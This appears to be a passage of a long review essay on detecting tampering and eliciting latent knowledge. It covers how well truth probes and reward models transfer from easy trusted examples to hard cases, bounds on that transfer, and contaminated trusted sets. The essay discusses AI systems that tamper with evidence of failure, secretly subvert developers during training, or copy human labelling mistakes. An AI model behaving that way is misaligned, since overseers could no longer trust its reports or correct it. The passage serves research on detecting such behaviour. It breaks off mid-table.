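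The large negative figures mean very little. On the capitals dataset, the floor and ceiling are only 0.04 apart, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.85, which is 0.04 below the floor, scores about −100% even though its AUROC is one of the better results in the table. On the authors dataset, the floor and ceiling are the same to two decimal places, and dividing by a difference that small can produce almost any number. One of the other probing methods scored −1,459%. Bob's rule was hard for the models to learn on these two datasets, so there was hardly any gap to recover. Mallen and colleagues average the AUROCs before calculating the ratio, which keeps these cases from distorting the overall 75%.

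A high percentage can also mislead. The probe recovered 73% of the gap on sums modulo 113, but its AUROC was only 0.57, a little better than guessing. Even on Alice's questions, a probe trained on the true labels reached only 0.60, so these models apparently encoded little information about the answers. On the nine datasets with a meaningful gap, recovery ranged from 40% to 92%.

Success also depended on which layer's activations the probe read. Probes in the middle layers tended to track the truth for Bob too, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's upcoming output instead, much as Jayabahu later found. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe achieved at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over guessing. A developer would need only trusted examples to apply this rule.

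Adding unlabelled hard questions did not help. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that needs almost no labels, looks for a probe that gives confident, opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation. It recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers fitted it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they fitted it on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones.

The experiment was easier than the real problem in some respects. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on correct answers for Alice, including answers to hard questions, which nobody could do for questions beyond human ability. This training may have made the truth easier to find in the activations. They also acknowledge an untested case, in which a model never tracks the truth but uses some other process that gives right answers only on questions people can check. The model would then look truthful on the easy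 examples, but a probe fitted on them couldn't find a truthful process because the model wouldn't have one.

Later work on ordinary models added some support for carryover from easy questions to hard ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on exam and trivia questions. On the exam questions, these probes generally did better than probes trained on exam questions. Probes also worked more consistently in more capable models. Those trained on positive statements failed on negated ones in all six topics with Llama-2-7B but succeeded in all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though any AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, counted as success.

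The same researchers used a probe to filter a model's answers to trivia questions, of which 55% were correct. The probe accepted four fifths of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, compared with about 20% of the ones it rejected. The probe's output was clearly related to truth, but a user who relied on it would still have found that more than a third of the accepted answers were wrong.

### When another rule fits the easy examples

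Around the same time as the first quirky models, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran a much wider test in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, with more mixed results. They studied reward models, which developers use to train other models. A reward model judges which of two responses follows an instruction better, so guessing would be right half the time. They created 69 pairs of datasets, trained a reward model on the first of each pair and tested it on the second.

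Some pairs simply differed as much as possible. A reward model based on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA and trained on Python programming problems judged answers about US history correctly 84% of the time. Another, trained on easy visual pattern puzzles written out as text, scored 75% on much harder ones. On their own, these results would suggest that the models had learned what it means to follow an instruction.

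Other pairs tested for specific mistakes. One test, in simplified form, gives the instruction to name an animal that barks without answering in capital letters, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often gave the higher score to the disobedient answer in capitals. They also gave higher scores to common human misconceptions, and to accurate answers when the instruction called for inaccurate ones.

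Clymer and colleagues looked for a simpler rule that could explain both the successes and the failures. One candidate was to pick the answer with lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. This rule is often right because good answers usually have lower perplexity than bad ones. Across the test sets, the reward model's choices matched this rule on 70% of examples and the correct labels on only 66%.

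The reward model probably wasn't following perplexity itself. If it had been, it should have relied on perplexity more when doing so worked well on the training data, but Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the two. They suggest instead that features common in internet text, such as the manner of a helpful or agreeable person, stand out more to a pretrained model, though their evidence for this is weak. The failures are well documented. Larger models did no better on the tests for specific mistakes but improved on the others.

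Clymer and colleagues collected 15 of the hardest pairs into a benchmark and compared seven ways of training the judge. The best method derived a direction from the model's activations, and it was close to chance or worse on six of the 15. They had chosen pairs on which standard fine-tuning did badly, so this isn't a typical failure rate. When trained and tested on the same kind of data, fine-tuning was right 94% of the time and the activation method 86%, but the activation method transferred better to new data. A developer who picked the method with the best score on trusted examples would therefore have missed the one that transferred best.

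### Three more realistic obstacles

Canavan and colleagues argue that most evaluations of this kind use convenient datasets. In February 2026, they published tests of three obstacles that developers are likely to meet in practice: a feature more prominent than truth, training data with few or no bad examples, and questions with no answer. They tested probes trained on an easy set, label-free methods such as CCS, and combinations of the two.

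Their easy set consists of the number comparisons described earlier. Adding other simple factual statements made little difference in early tests. Going from this easy set to the hard tasks is a much bigger leap than going from eighth-grade science to college science, because the easy and hard tasks have almost nothing in common except that both include true and false statements.

To test the first obstacle, they gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems and asked which was more correct. They then added a sentence saying that a professor believed the answer given by one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two.

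The probes may still have detected truth rather than agreement with the professor. A professor's opinion is normally good evidence, so the model may have become less sure of the right answer, and a perfect probe would then reflect that doubt. The results on political statements are harder to explain this way. Each statement had a label for factual accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. Even with a prompt about accuracy, nearly every method gave answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels.

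The second obstacle resembles the shortage of tampering examples in Redwood's work. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which secretly download and run malware. They trained detectors on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. With 99% or 100% safe sequences, the easy-set probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, while every other method scored 0.75 or less.

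The easy-set probe has an advantage here because it never trains on the commands, so it doesn't matter how few are malicious. Its number comparisons include many false statements, which provide the contrast that a set of safe commands lacks. This is probably the best evidence that an unrelated trusted set can be useful for safety. But the same probe scored only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model, which a developer who tested only the larger model would not have known. CCS reached 0.75 on the smaller model when half of its training commands were malicious.

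The data may also contain an unintended clue. A weaker model had written at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A detector could have used this difference to improve its results without recognising anything malicious.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, partly attributes the poor results of the methods without labels to the length of the answers. The safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a probe that picked up on length would have learned a prominent feature that was useless for telling them apart.

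### Questions without an answer

For the third obstacle, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and give the opinions a score in the middle. They measured this with the formula

relative confidence = ½Var(*G*) / [½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(*μ*ɢ − *μ*ᴘ)²]

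where *G* stands for the scores on mathematics, *P* for the scores on political opinions, and *μ* for the average of each. If every opinion gets the same score, halfway between the high scores for right solutions and the low scores for wrong ones, the result is 1. If the two groups of scores look the same, it is 0.5.

Some methods ranked correct mathematics solutions above incorrect ones with an AUROC above 0.8, but none had a relative confidence of 0.6 or more, meaning that they were about as confident about matters of opinion as about arithmetic. One method that repeatedly trains on the model's own guesses ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Others learned to separate mathematics from politics, which also lowers relative confidence because it moves the averages for the two subjects apart.

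A probe can't learn when to be unsure from a set of easy number comparisons, because every comparison has a definite answer. The researchers trained their upper-bound probe on the correct labels, which included a target of 0.5 for opinions. A developer could add examples with that target to a trusted set, but only for questions that people already recognise as having no answer. Questions that have an answer the model doesn't know are harder to identify in advance.

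Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining methods would help. One approach trains one probe on both the easy labels and the CCS objective, so that the easy labels rule out irrelevant features while the hard examples show which features matter for the task. Another creates 128 or 256 candidate probes without labels and weights them by how well they do on the easy set. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on that set gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

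The combinations helped in some tests. The only methods that tracked accuracy rather than political leaning were ensembles of probes built from the directions in which the activations vary most. But these ensembles failed a similar test on online comments, detecting toxicity when the prompt asked about sexual content. No technique did well on all three obstacles. The study did not include methods that fine-tune the whole model, which might do better.

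### Simple facts, counting and arithmetic

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (April 2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi asked the narrower question of how many steps a task can involve before a probe fitted on simple facts stops working. They started with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and made them harder in stages without requiring other kinds of knowledge. This separates the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter, since most of the earlier experiments changed both at once.

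In the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, probes fitted on the simple statements also worked on negated statements and on pairs of facts joined by "and". They did poorly on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. When the researchers varied the list length, the problem began at three cities. With two, the model can check whether both are in the country without counting.

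Training on a slightly harder task didn't solve the problem. A probe fitted on the two-city lists scored 0.57 on the five-city lists, while one fitted on the five-city lists reached 0.82. So the activations contained information about the right answer, but the probe trained on easier labels missed most of it. In arithmetic, too, probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two and worse still on sums with three.

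The results also depended on the layer. Between layers 4 and 10, probes classified the simple statements almost perfectly but ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. They had apparently learned something closer to whether a city and a country belong together than to whether the sentence is true. Probes trained on the same data a few layers later handled both kinds of statement.

The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. Putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it changed the direction that probes learned, and probes fitted on the bare statements did not work reliably with this wording. Adding only the question barely changed the direction. When both training and testing used a question of this kind followed by "Answer:", probes fitted on one-step arithmetic transferred perfectly to the simple facts, but transfer to the counting tasks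 stayed poor.

Poulis and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion parameters and read only the last position in each prompt. The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain some of the decline. They did not examine the models' own answers, so it is unclear how many of the harder statements the models could judge correctly.

### Why some transfers work and others fail

A low score on hard questions can have two causes. One is that the model has not worked out the answer, so there is nothing to elicit and better labels can't help. This probably explains the low scores on sums modulo 113, where even a probe trained on correct labels barely beat guessing, and on much of the three-step arithmetic. A probe reads what the model has computed by a certain point in the text, and a model that needs to write out its working may not have the answer by then.

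In the other failure, the information is there, but a probe trained on the easy labels learns something else, as with the five-city lists. A developer without hard labels would probably see no results at all, and any they did see would be equally poor in both cases. The experimenters could tell the two failures apart only because they could train a second probe on the hard answers.

The size of the gap in difficulty explains little about how well labels carry over. Labels on third-grade questions gave more than half the benefit of labels on college-level ones, while going from two cities to three caused a sharp decline. Whether the model handles the hard question the same way as the easy one seems to matter more. Recalling a fact about college biology may be much like recalling one about third-grade biology, whereas counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results.

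The other main difference is whether truth conflicts with something else the model may have learned to prefer, such as plausibility, on the hard questions. In the exam questions of Hase and colleagues it mostly doesn't, so a model that prefers plausible answers will often choose the same option as one that prefers true answers. When Clymer and colleagues and Canavan and colleagues deliberately separated the two, performance fell. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast. Its probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, but scored only about 0.55 on answers that a model had changed to please the user. This is another case of the identification problem, which is more serious for safety than for exams because tampering and flattery succeed by making a false answer look good.

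The quirky models are a partial exception, since Bob's rule does compete with the truth and probes in the middle layers were mostly unaffected by it. But the models learned Bob's rule in a brief period of fine-tuning, while the tendency to agree with a professor or to sort statements by their politics probably comes from the much larger body of text on which the model first trained. If so, a probe may be less likely to pick up a rule learned in fine-tuning than one learned from that earlier text.

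In all of these experiments, somebody knows the hidden answers to the hard questions, so a probe that reports what a well-informed person would believe scores just as well as one that reports the truth. Clymer and colleagues accept that models could do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgement, and suggest testing transfer on tasks where models already outperform people. Their example is predicting the next word of a text, which language models do better than humans and anyone can check by reading on.

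## How large and how varied must the trusted set be?

A developer can enlarge a trusted set by collecting more examples of the kinds it already contains or by adding new kinds. More examples of the existing kinds reduce sampling error, which arises because a finite set represents the situations it came from imperfectly. They do not reduce coverage error, which comes from situations that the set never includes.

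Suppose a detector makes no mistakes on *n* trusted examples held out of training. If its true error rate on such examples were *p*, the chance of making no mistakes would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 3,000 examples without a mistake give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about one in a thousand. This bound applies only to cases like the ones tested. If no trusted program overwrites Python's print function, the test gives no information about programs that do.

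### Counting templates

Roger and colleagues' diamond programs, which add 76 hard action templates to the 29 easy ones in untrusted cases, show how large the gap can be. Each program contains one to four actions by the protector and three to five by the robber, so the shortest has four. Suppose, for illustration, that each action in an untrusted program were equally likely to come from any of the 105 templates. The chance that a four-action program used only easy ones would be

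(29/105)⁴ ≈ 0.0058

or about 0.6%. For the longest programs, with nine actions, it would be about one in 100,000. If all the permitted numbers of actions were equally common, about 18 of the 20,000 untrusted training programs would contain only easy actions.

The real proportions differ, partly because the researchers adjusted the mix of outcomes. Each version of the dataset keeps 57 hard templates, which raises the figure for four actions to 1.3%. Either way, nearly every untrusted program would contain something absent from the 5,000 trusted ones, and collecting 50,000 trusted programs wouldn't change that.

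An unfamiliar action doesn't always cause an error, though. The detectors succeeded on hard actions absent from training, which suggests that the model handled them much like familiar ones. But when Roger and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller models trained on little code, the results varied widely depending on which templates they left out. So how much a gap in the examples matters can depend on the model.

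### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much a classifier's error can grow when it moves from one kind of data to another. Call the trusted distribution *T* and the untrusted one *U*, and let ε(*h*) be the error rate of a classifier *h* from some family *H*. Their bound is

ε_U(*h*) ≤ ε_T(*h*) + ½*d*(*T*, *U*) + λ

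The error on untrusted cases is at most the error on trusted cases, plus a measure of how different the two distributions are, plus the error that even the best compromise would make. The difference is

*d*(*T*, *U*) = 2 max |P_U(*h* ≠ *h*′) − P_T(*h* ≠ *h*′)|

where the maximum runs over all pairs of classifiers *h* and *h*′ in the family. It is large if two classifiers agree on trusted cases but often disagree on untrusted ones. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of ε_T + ε_U that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

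The truth classifier and the appearance classifier are such a pair, since they disagree on fake positives, which make up 10% of the untrusted training programs. If the family contained only these two, ½*d* would be about 0.10, and λ would be zero because the truth classifier is right everywhere. Neither classifier makes errors on trusted programs, so the bound on each one's error rate is 10%. The appearance classifier does make that many errors, while the truth classifier makes none. The bound limits the error rate, but a developer can't use it to tell which of the two they have trained.

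Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of slides from Columbia University, gives a related bound that separates the effect of sample size:

R_U(*ĥ*) ≤ min R_U(*h*) + 2*C*√(*V*/*n*) + 2E|*f*_T − *f*_U| + 2TV(*T*, *U*)

Here R_U is the error rate on untrusted cases, *ĥ* is the classifier learned from *n* trusted examples, *C* is a constant, and *V* measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. The functions *f*_T and *f*_U give the correct labels for trusted and untrusted cases, so the third term is zero if the two functions are the same. TV is the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

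Only the term with *n* shrinks as the trusted set grows, and halving it takes four times as many examples. In the illustration with four-action programs, TV is at least 0.994, so the last term alone is almost 2. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Ben-David and colleagues' measure can be smaller because it excludes differences that never make two classifiers in the family disagree. For example, a new but harmless action adds nothing to *d* if no classifier in the family responds to it.

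Developers can estimate *d* from unlabelled examples, but not λ, which depends on the correct answers to untrusted cases. They have to assume that some classifier in the family works well on both sets.

### Why reweighting cannot fill a gap

If trusted and untrusted cases differ in their mix of kinds, one remedy is to give more weight to trusted examples of the kinds that are underrepresented in the trusted set. Weighting each trusted example by *U*(*x*)/*T*(*x*), its density among untrusted cases divided by its density among trusted ones, turns an average over trusted cases into an average over untrusted ones. This works only if *T*(*x*) is above zero wherever *U*(*x*) is.

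| Kind of action | Share of trusted cases | Share of untrusted cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| Uncommon | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Never in a trusted case | 0% | 40% | Undefined |

After reweighting, the familiar and uncommon kinds count for 10% and 50% of the total, as they should. The other 40% is missing because there are no examples of the third kind to weight. A classifier that is right on the familiar and uncommon kinds but always wrong on the missing one would have an estimated error rate of zero and a true error rate of 40%.

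When a kind of case is present but very rare in the trusted set, reweighting works in principle but needs a lot of data. Suppose a kind makes up half of all untrusted cases but only one in a thousand trusted examples. Each trusted example of that kind would get a weight of 500, and in a trusted set of 1,000, the estimate for half of all untrusted cases would rest on about one example.

### When a few hundred examples are enough

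A developer may need surprisingly few labels when coverage is good. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to spend a fixed labelling budget. They set hypothetical prices of one dollar for a reliable label and ten cents for an error-prone one. Using yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, they trained Llama-3 8B first on error-prone labels from a smaller language model and then on reliable ones.

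| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

On a small budget, many poor labels were better than a few good ones. At $257, it was best to split the money roughly evenly between the two, and at the highest budget it was best to buy only good labels. Putting two solved examples in the prompt raised accuracy by up to five points at no extra cost.

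Larger models needed fewer labels. On a broad set of exam questions, 256 or 1,024 reliable labels did not consistently bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, but they brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter version knew. Ten labels were enough for GPT-4o-mini to reach 92%, though OpenAI's earlier training of that model may have made these questions unusually easy for it. Mallen and Belrose argue that the labels mostly bring out existing knowledge, because training on a few dozen or a few hundred questions improved answers to unrelated ones.

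The training and test questions in this study were very similar, so it tested the size of the set but not its coverage. The benchmarks were also too unreliable to measure accuracy above 99%, which a tampering detector might need. Mallen and Belrose assume that a reliable label for any question can be bought at some price, and one of their methods spends the money on the questions the model is least sure about. In eliciting latent knowledge, those may be questions that nobody can answer. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* has a similar limitation. Its bounds cover training on a weighted mixture of a large, inaccurate set and a small, accurate one, but the accurate set has to come from the cases to be judged.

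An experiment on images shows more directly what a small clean set can correct. In the Waterbirds dataset, a network must classify pictures of birds as landbirds or waterbirds. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matches the bird's usual habitat, so a network can get most of them right by looking at the background. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the network does worst.

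In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network normally and then replaced only its last layer, which combines 2,048 internal features into a prediction. They fitted the new layer on about 500 pictures, with equal numbers of each combination. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. They also varied what the network had learned beforehand.

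| Earlier training | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| General images, then Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| General images, then Waterbirds without any mismatched backgrounds | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| Waterbirds only | 6.9% | 53.9% |

The network in the second row had been trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, but it had still learned features that describe the birds. The small set was needed only to determine which features to use, and it was not enough to learn the features from. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on the small set, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%.

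Roger and colleagues describe their trusted-set probe as similar in spirit to this method, but the two use different kinds of clean sets. Half of the 500 Waterbirds pictures show a bird against the wrong background, so a layer that relies on backgrounds gets them wrong. The trusted diamond programs contain no fake positives, which is like having a Waterbirds set where every bird is in its usual habitat. A layer could not learn from such a set whether to use the bird or the background, however many pictures it contained.

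More recent work also suggests that the make-up of the clean set matters. Experiments in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) indicate that retraining the last layer brings no improvement if the clean set has the same balance of groups as the original training data. For Waterbirds, that would mean about 25 mismatched pictures in 500. The point is disputed, because earlier research found that a set with this imbalance was enough to help. Even a balanced set may not fully solve the problem. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it could improve performance on the worst groups, but the classifier remained susceptible to misleading cues.

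A few hundred examples can be enough if the model already represents the right answer in a form a simple classifier can read, and if the examples include cases where the right answer and its likely substitutes differ. The cases to be judged must also resemble the examples in whatever ways affect the classifier. The developer must still tolerate some mistakes, since even the retrained Waterbirds network misclassified 7% of the examples in the group where it did worst.

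### What variety adds

If a developer can obtain only a few hundred examples, it is usually better to spread them over many kinds of case. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 49 datasets of correct and incorrect answers, covering 17 types of task. They first trained a probe on one dataset, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite people to repeat common misconceptions. The probe was right 82% of the time on new questions from TruthfulQA but only 54% of the time on eight other datasets, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

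They then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 types of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other types. Accuracy rose to about 70%. Training on ten examples from each dataset, roughly 400 in total, worked about as well as training on 800 from each, more than 30,000 in total. Adding more types of task, however, generally kept improving the results.

Even so, 70% is a modest improvement on the 65% achieved by asking the model whether an answer was correct. The 41 datasets also left a gap in coverage. When Liu and colleagues added training examples from the test datasets, one of their two kinds of probe improved from 69% to 79%.

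Roger and colleagues varied the trusted set in their generated stories. One variant removed only the requirement that trusted stories be in very simple English. The evidence and dirtiness probes worked reasonably well on both versions, so the difference in style was probably not the main obstacle for these probes.

An easier variant puts a story in the trusted set if it contains none of 14 words, including "hack", "fake" and "auditor". This allows a much wider range of plots and styles. Both probes solved this variant completely, as far as the researchers could measure. But its untrusted stories were also less misleading. The AI's honest plans rarely sounded like tampering, and no outsiders tried to make a success look like a failure. The better results could come from the wider trusted set, the easier untrusted stories, or both.

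The study of truthfulness by Ying and colleagues shows how badly a narrow set can mislead. Besides five ordinary kinds of truth, they tested prompts that tell the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers counted true statements as lies. A probe trained on these examples had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, which means it tended to rank true and false statements in the wrong order.

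The reversed labels explain much of this. A probe that identified true statements perfectly but labelled them as lies would score 0 on the ordinary examples. The score of 0.28 suggests that the probe relied partly on literal truth and partly on something else. A developer who had only the examples with reversed labels could not know that the probe's output should be reversed elsewhere.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of lie together, including answers changed to please the user, it did about as well on each kind as the best specialised probe. So the model's activations contained a direction that worked for every kind, but training on a single kind often failed to find it. They tested this probe only on new examples of the kinds it was trained on, so the result doesn't show whether it would catch a new kind of lie. They recommend making the training data as diverse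 as possible, but warn that coverage is "never guaranteed".

How varied the trusted set must be can also depend on how the model was trained. In the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on four ordinary kinds of truth scored 0.74 on answers changed to please the user. They scored 0.62 in the chat version, which was trained further as an assistant. A trusted set that covers one version of a model reasonably well may therefore be too narrow for the next.

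### Checking coverage without hard labels

A developer can test whether trusted and untrusted cases look alike by training a classifier to tell them apart, much as dirtiness probing does, and measuring its AUROC on new examples. The developer needs to know only which set each example came from, not the correct answers. An AUROC near 1 means the sets barely overlap in the features the classifier uses.

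A high score doesn't show whether the difference matters. In Redwood's function dataset, it could come from function length alone. A low score can also be misleading. Suppose 1% of untrusted cases involve a kind of tampering that is absent from the trusted set, and the other 99% are just like trusted cases. A classifier that recognised every tampered case would have an AUROC of only 0.505. Developers should also look at the individual cases that seem least like trusted ones. Among 5,000 untrusted cases, 50 would stand out, although people might be unable to tell whether those were tampering or something new and harmless.

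Developers can also train several classifiers that all fit the trusted set and compare their answers on untrusted cases. If two of them disagree on 10% of the cases, their error rates add up to at least 10%, so at least one is wrong on 5% or more. Agreement is less informative, because classifiers trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes.

Ying and colleagues found a measure that predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer from one kind of truth to another. It compares the directions of two probes, giving more weight to directions in which the test activations vary more. But one of the two probes has to be trained on labels for the new kind of truth, so the measure can't be used where those labels don't exist.

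A stricter test is to train without one whole category of trusted examples, then test on that category. For the diamond programs, one could leave out every template that adds a decoy object. Testing on a random sample of the same data can greatly overstate how well a probe generalises, as it did for the TruthfulQA probe.

The number of categories then limits what the test can show. Suppose a developer has 14 categories and the method passes on each one when that category is left out. By the same reasoning as for single examples, the method could still fail on up to 19% of new categories, at 95% confidence. Even this bound assumes that new categories are drawn in the same way as the old ones, but people chose the trusted categories because they could understand them.

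The appearance classifier would pass this test whichever category of trusted programs the developer leaves out. Only a category containing fake positives could make it fail, and someone would first have to recognise those fakes and label them correctly.

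## What happens when some trusted examples are not clean?

A correctly labeled fake positive would be very useful in a trusted set, because the diamond looks safe but is not. If people mistake the fake positive for a real one, they label the diamond as safe, and a method fitted to the set learns to accept that kind of tampering.

### How contamination gets in

Some contamination comes from ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a question, pressing the wrong key or missing something in a long recording. Sets that nobody has checked one example at a time can be much more contaminated. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) reports that in a Yahoo benchmark, 122 of the 259 files contain anomalies in the part meant for training. People usually train anomaly detectors on the assumption that this part is normal, but according to *An Evidence-Based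 Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025), real training data rarely satisfy it, because people typically don't know the anomalies in advance.

Tampering enters a trusted set differently, because reviewers remove only what they notice. Suppose 1,000 episodes include 30 with clumsy tampering and 10 with tampering that fools even careful reviewers. The reviewers discard the 30 and certify the other 970, so contamination falls from 4% to about 1%. But all the remaining tampering is the kind that fools people, which a detector most needs to catch.

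An AI may also tamper in ways too small for anyone to notice. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, suggests in his 2025 essay *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that a model secretly working against its developers might already take small subversive actions during training. A serious betrayal after deployment would then have precedents in the training set. Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to collect a set that is diverse enough and also free of such behaviour. If so, adding variety makes the set harder to keep clean, because people must be able to check each new kind of episode.

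### Mistakes that a reporter can copy

The direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss on error-free labels, but human mistakes give the human simulator a lower loss. Suppose people label 10,000 episodes, and in 20 of them a convincing replica leads them to answer "safe" when the diamond is gone. The human simulator reproduces all 10,000 labels. The direct translator correctly answers "gone" in those 20 episodes, and training penalises it for those answers.

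Christiano and colleagues discuss errors in the trusted examples in an appendix to their report. They note that other writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, see such errors as the core obstacle to honest answers, and that Yudkowsky expects them to cause problems for sufficiently powerful AI. Christiano and colleagues are less worried, partly because they know of several promising ways to deal with bad data. They also argue that a training method that favoured the direct translator on perfect data would still favour it if there were few enough errors.

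How small the error rate must be depends on how strongly training favors the direct translator and on the size of the set. Suppose training favors the direct translator strongly enough to outweigh five wrong labels, and one label in 1,000 is wrong in a way the human simulator can copy. A set of 1,000 contains about one such error, so training produces the direct translator. A set of 100,000 contains about 100, so adding labels of the same quality makes the result worse by leading training to produce the human simulator instead.

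For this reason, one of the four remedies in the appendix is to train the reporter on fewer labels. If 10,000 labels are enough, any error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. But some ways of learning from less data could favour the human simulator. For example, a reporter that shares the predictor's parameters might learn faster by reusing what the predictor knows about people. Christiano and colleagues also expect that in the hardest cases, an honest reporter may be complex enough to need a lot of data.

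They also suggest a more forgiving loss that penalises an answer only when a person judges it unambiguously worse than an alternative, rather than rewarding exact imitation. The human simulator would then get no advantage from copying arbitrary choices, such as wording. It would still get one from copying confident mistakes, because a person fooled by a replica would firmly reject the correct answer, "gone".

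Another remedy is to train an AI critic to point out how a person's judgement might be wrong. The critic could often leave people too unsure to answer, as long as they remained confident about a reasonable number of cases. Christiano and colleagues have in mind an error rate of around one in a billion on those cases, which they say does not seem extraordinary. That looks optimistic given the inspection results described below, although those inspectors had no critic.

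The last remedy is to look for the few labels that most influence which reporter training produces, then recheck or discard them. Researchers can estimate a label's influence from the gradient of the loss. This requires some situations where the two reporters would disagree, but researchers do not need to know the right answers there.

### Random and systematic errors

A labelling mistake helps the human simulator only if the simulator can predict it. If a labeller presses the wrong key in a random 1% of episodes, no reporter can learn when that will happen. Such slips hurt the human simulator and the direct translator equally, and with enough data they average out. But a replica that fools people every time produces a consistent error, which the human simulator can learn to predict.

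The best-known experiments on this difference are in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023), which used weak models as stand-ins for human supervisors. The researchers trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. The larger models consistently did better than their small supervisors, though worse than models trained on correct labels. They also copied some of the supervisors' errors. In many cases, a larger model agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which can happen only if the two share some mistakes.

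Burns and colleagues tested which errors a student copies by training linear probes on a language model's features for a set of science questions. In one condition, the supervisor was a probe that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its errors exactly. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. In another condition, the researchers started with correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was as inaccurate as the supervisor's labels. Students trained on this set were substantially more accurate than its labels. When the researchers added random flips to a weak supervisor's labels, the student's accuracy came close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips, because the student had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

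In a more extreme test, every prompt included a sentence giving the weak supervisor's answer, so the student could imitate the supervisor by copying it. Ordinary training then closed 0.2% of the performance gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. A modified loss that encourages the student to make confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor, closed 4.6%, compared with about 80% on the original tasks.

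Burns and colleagues found in their main experiments that larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did. This is encouraging, but the researchers warn that it may not hold for human supervisors. Language models learn from human text and may become very good at predicting what people will say, whereas little in the students' training would have taught them how a smaller model errs.

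*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a more recent theoretical account of which supervisor errors a student inherits. It divides each supervisor's error into a part that a linear student can represent and a part it cannot. In the simplest case, the student inherits all of the first part and filters out the second. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. A reporter that can model human reasoning can represent human errors, so by this account it would inherit them.

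Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled examples are not enough to determine which supervisors to rely on. They construct two situations that produce identical unlabelled data, but the best weight for the first of two supervisors is 5/8 in one and 3/8 in the other. Developers need some clean labels to decide, though possibly not many, because the number depends on how many choices between supervisors remain open, not on how complex the student's representation is. These labels may contain random errors that average out to zero, but not systematic errors.

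Clean labels from a neighbouring task can help too. In *Trust Functions* (2026), Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi trained a small network to predict from a weak model's activations whether the model's answer was right. They fitted it on one set of exam questions with known answers, used it to score the weak model's answers on five other sets, and trained a stronger model on only the highest-scoring answers.

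| Weak model | Stronger model | Before training | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
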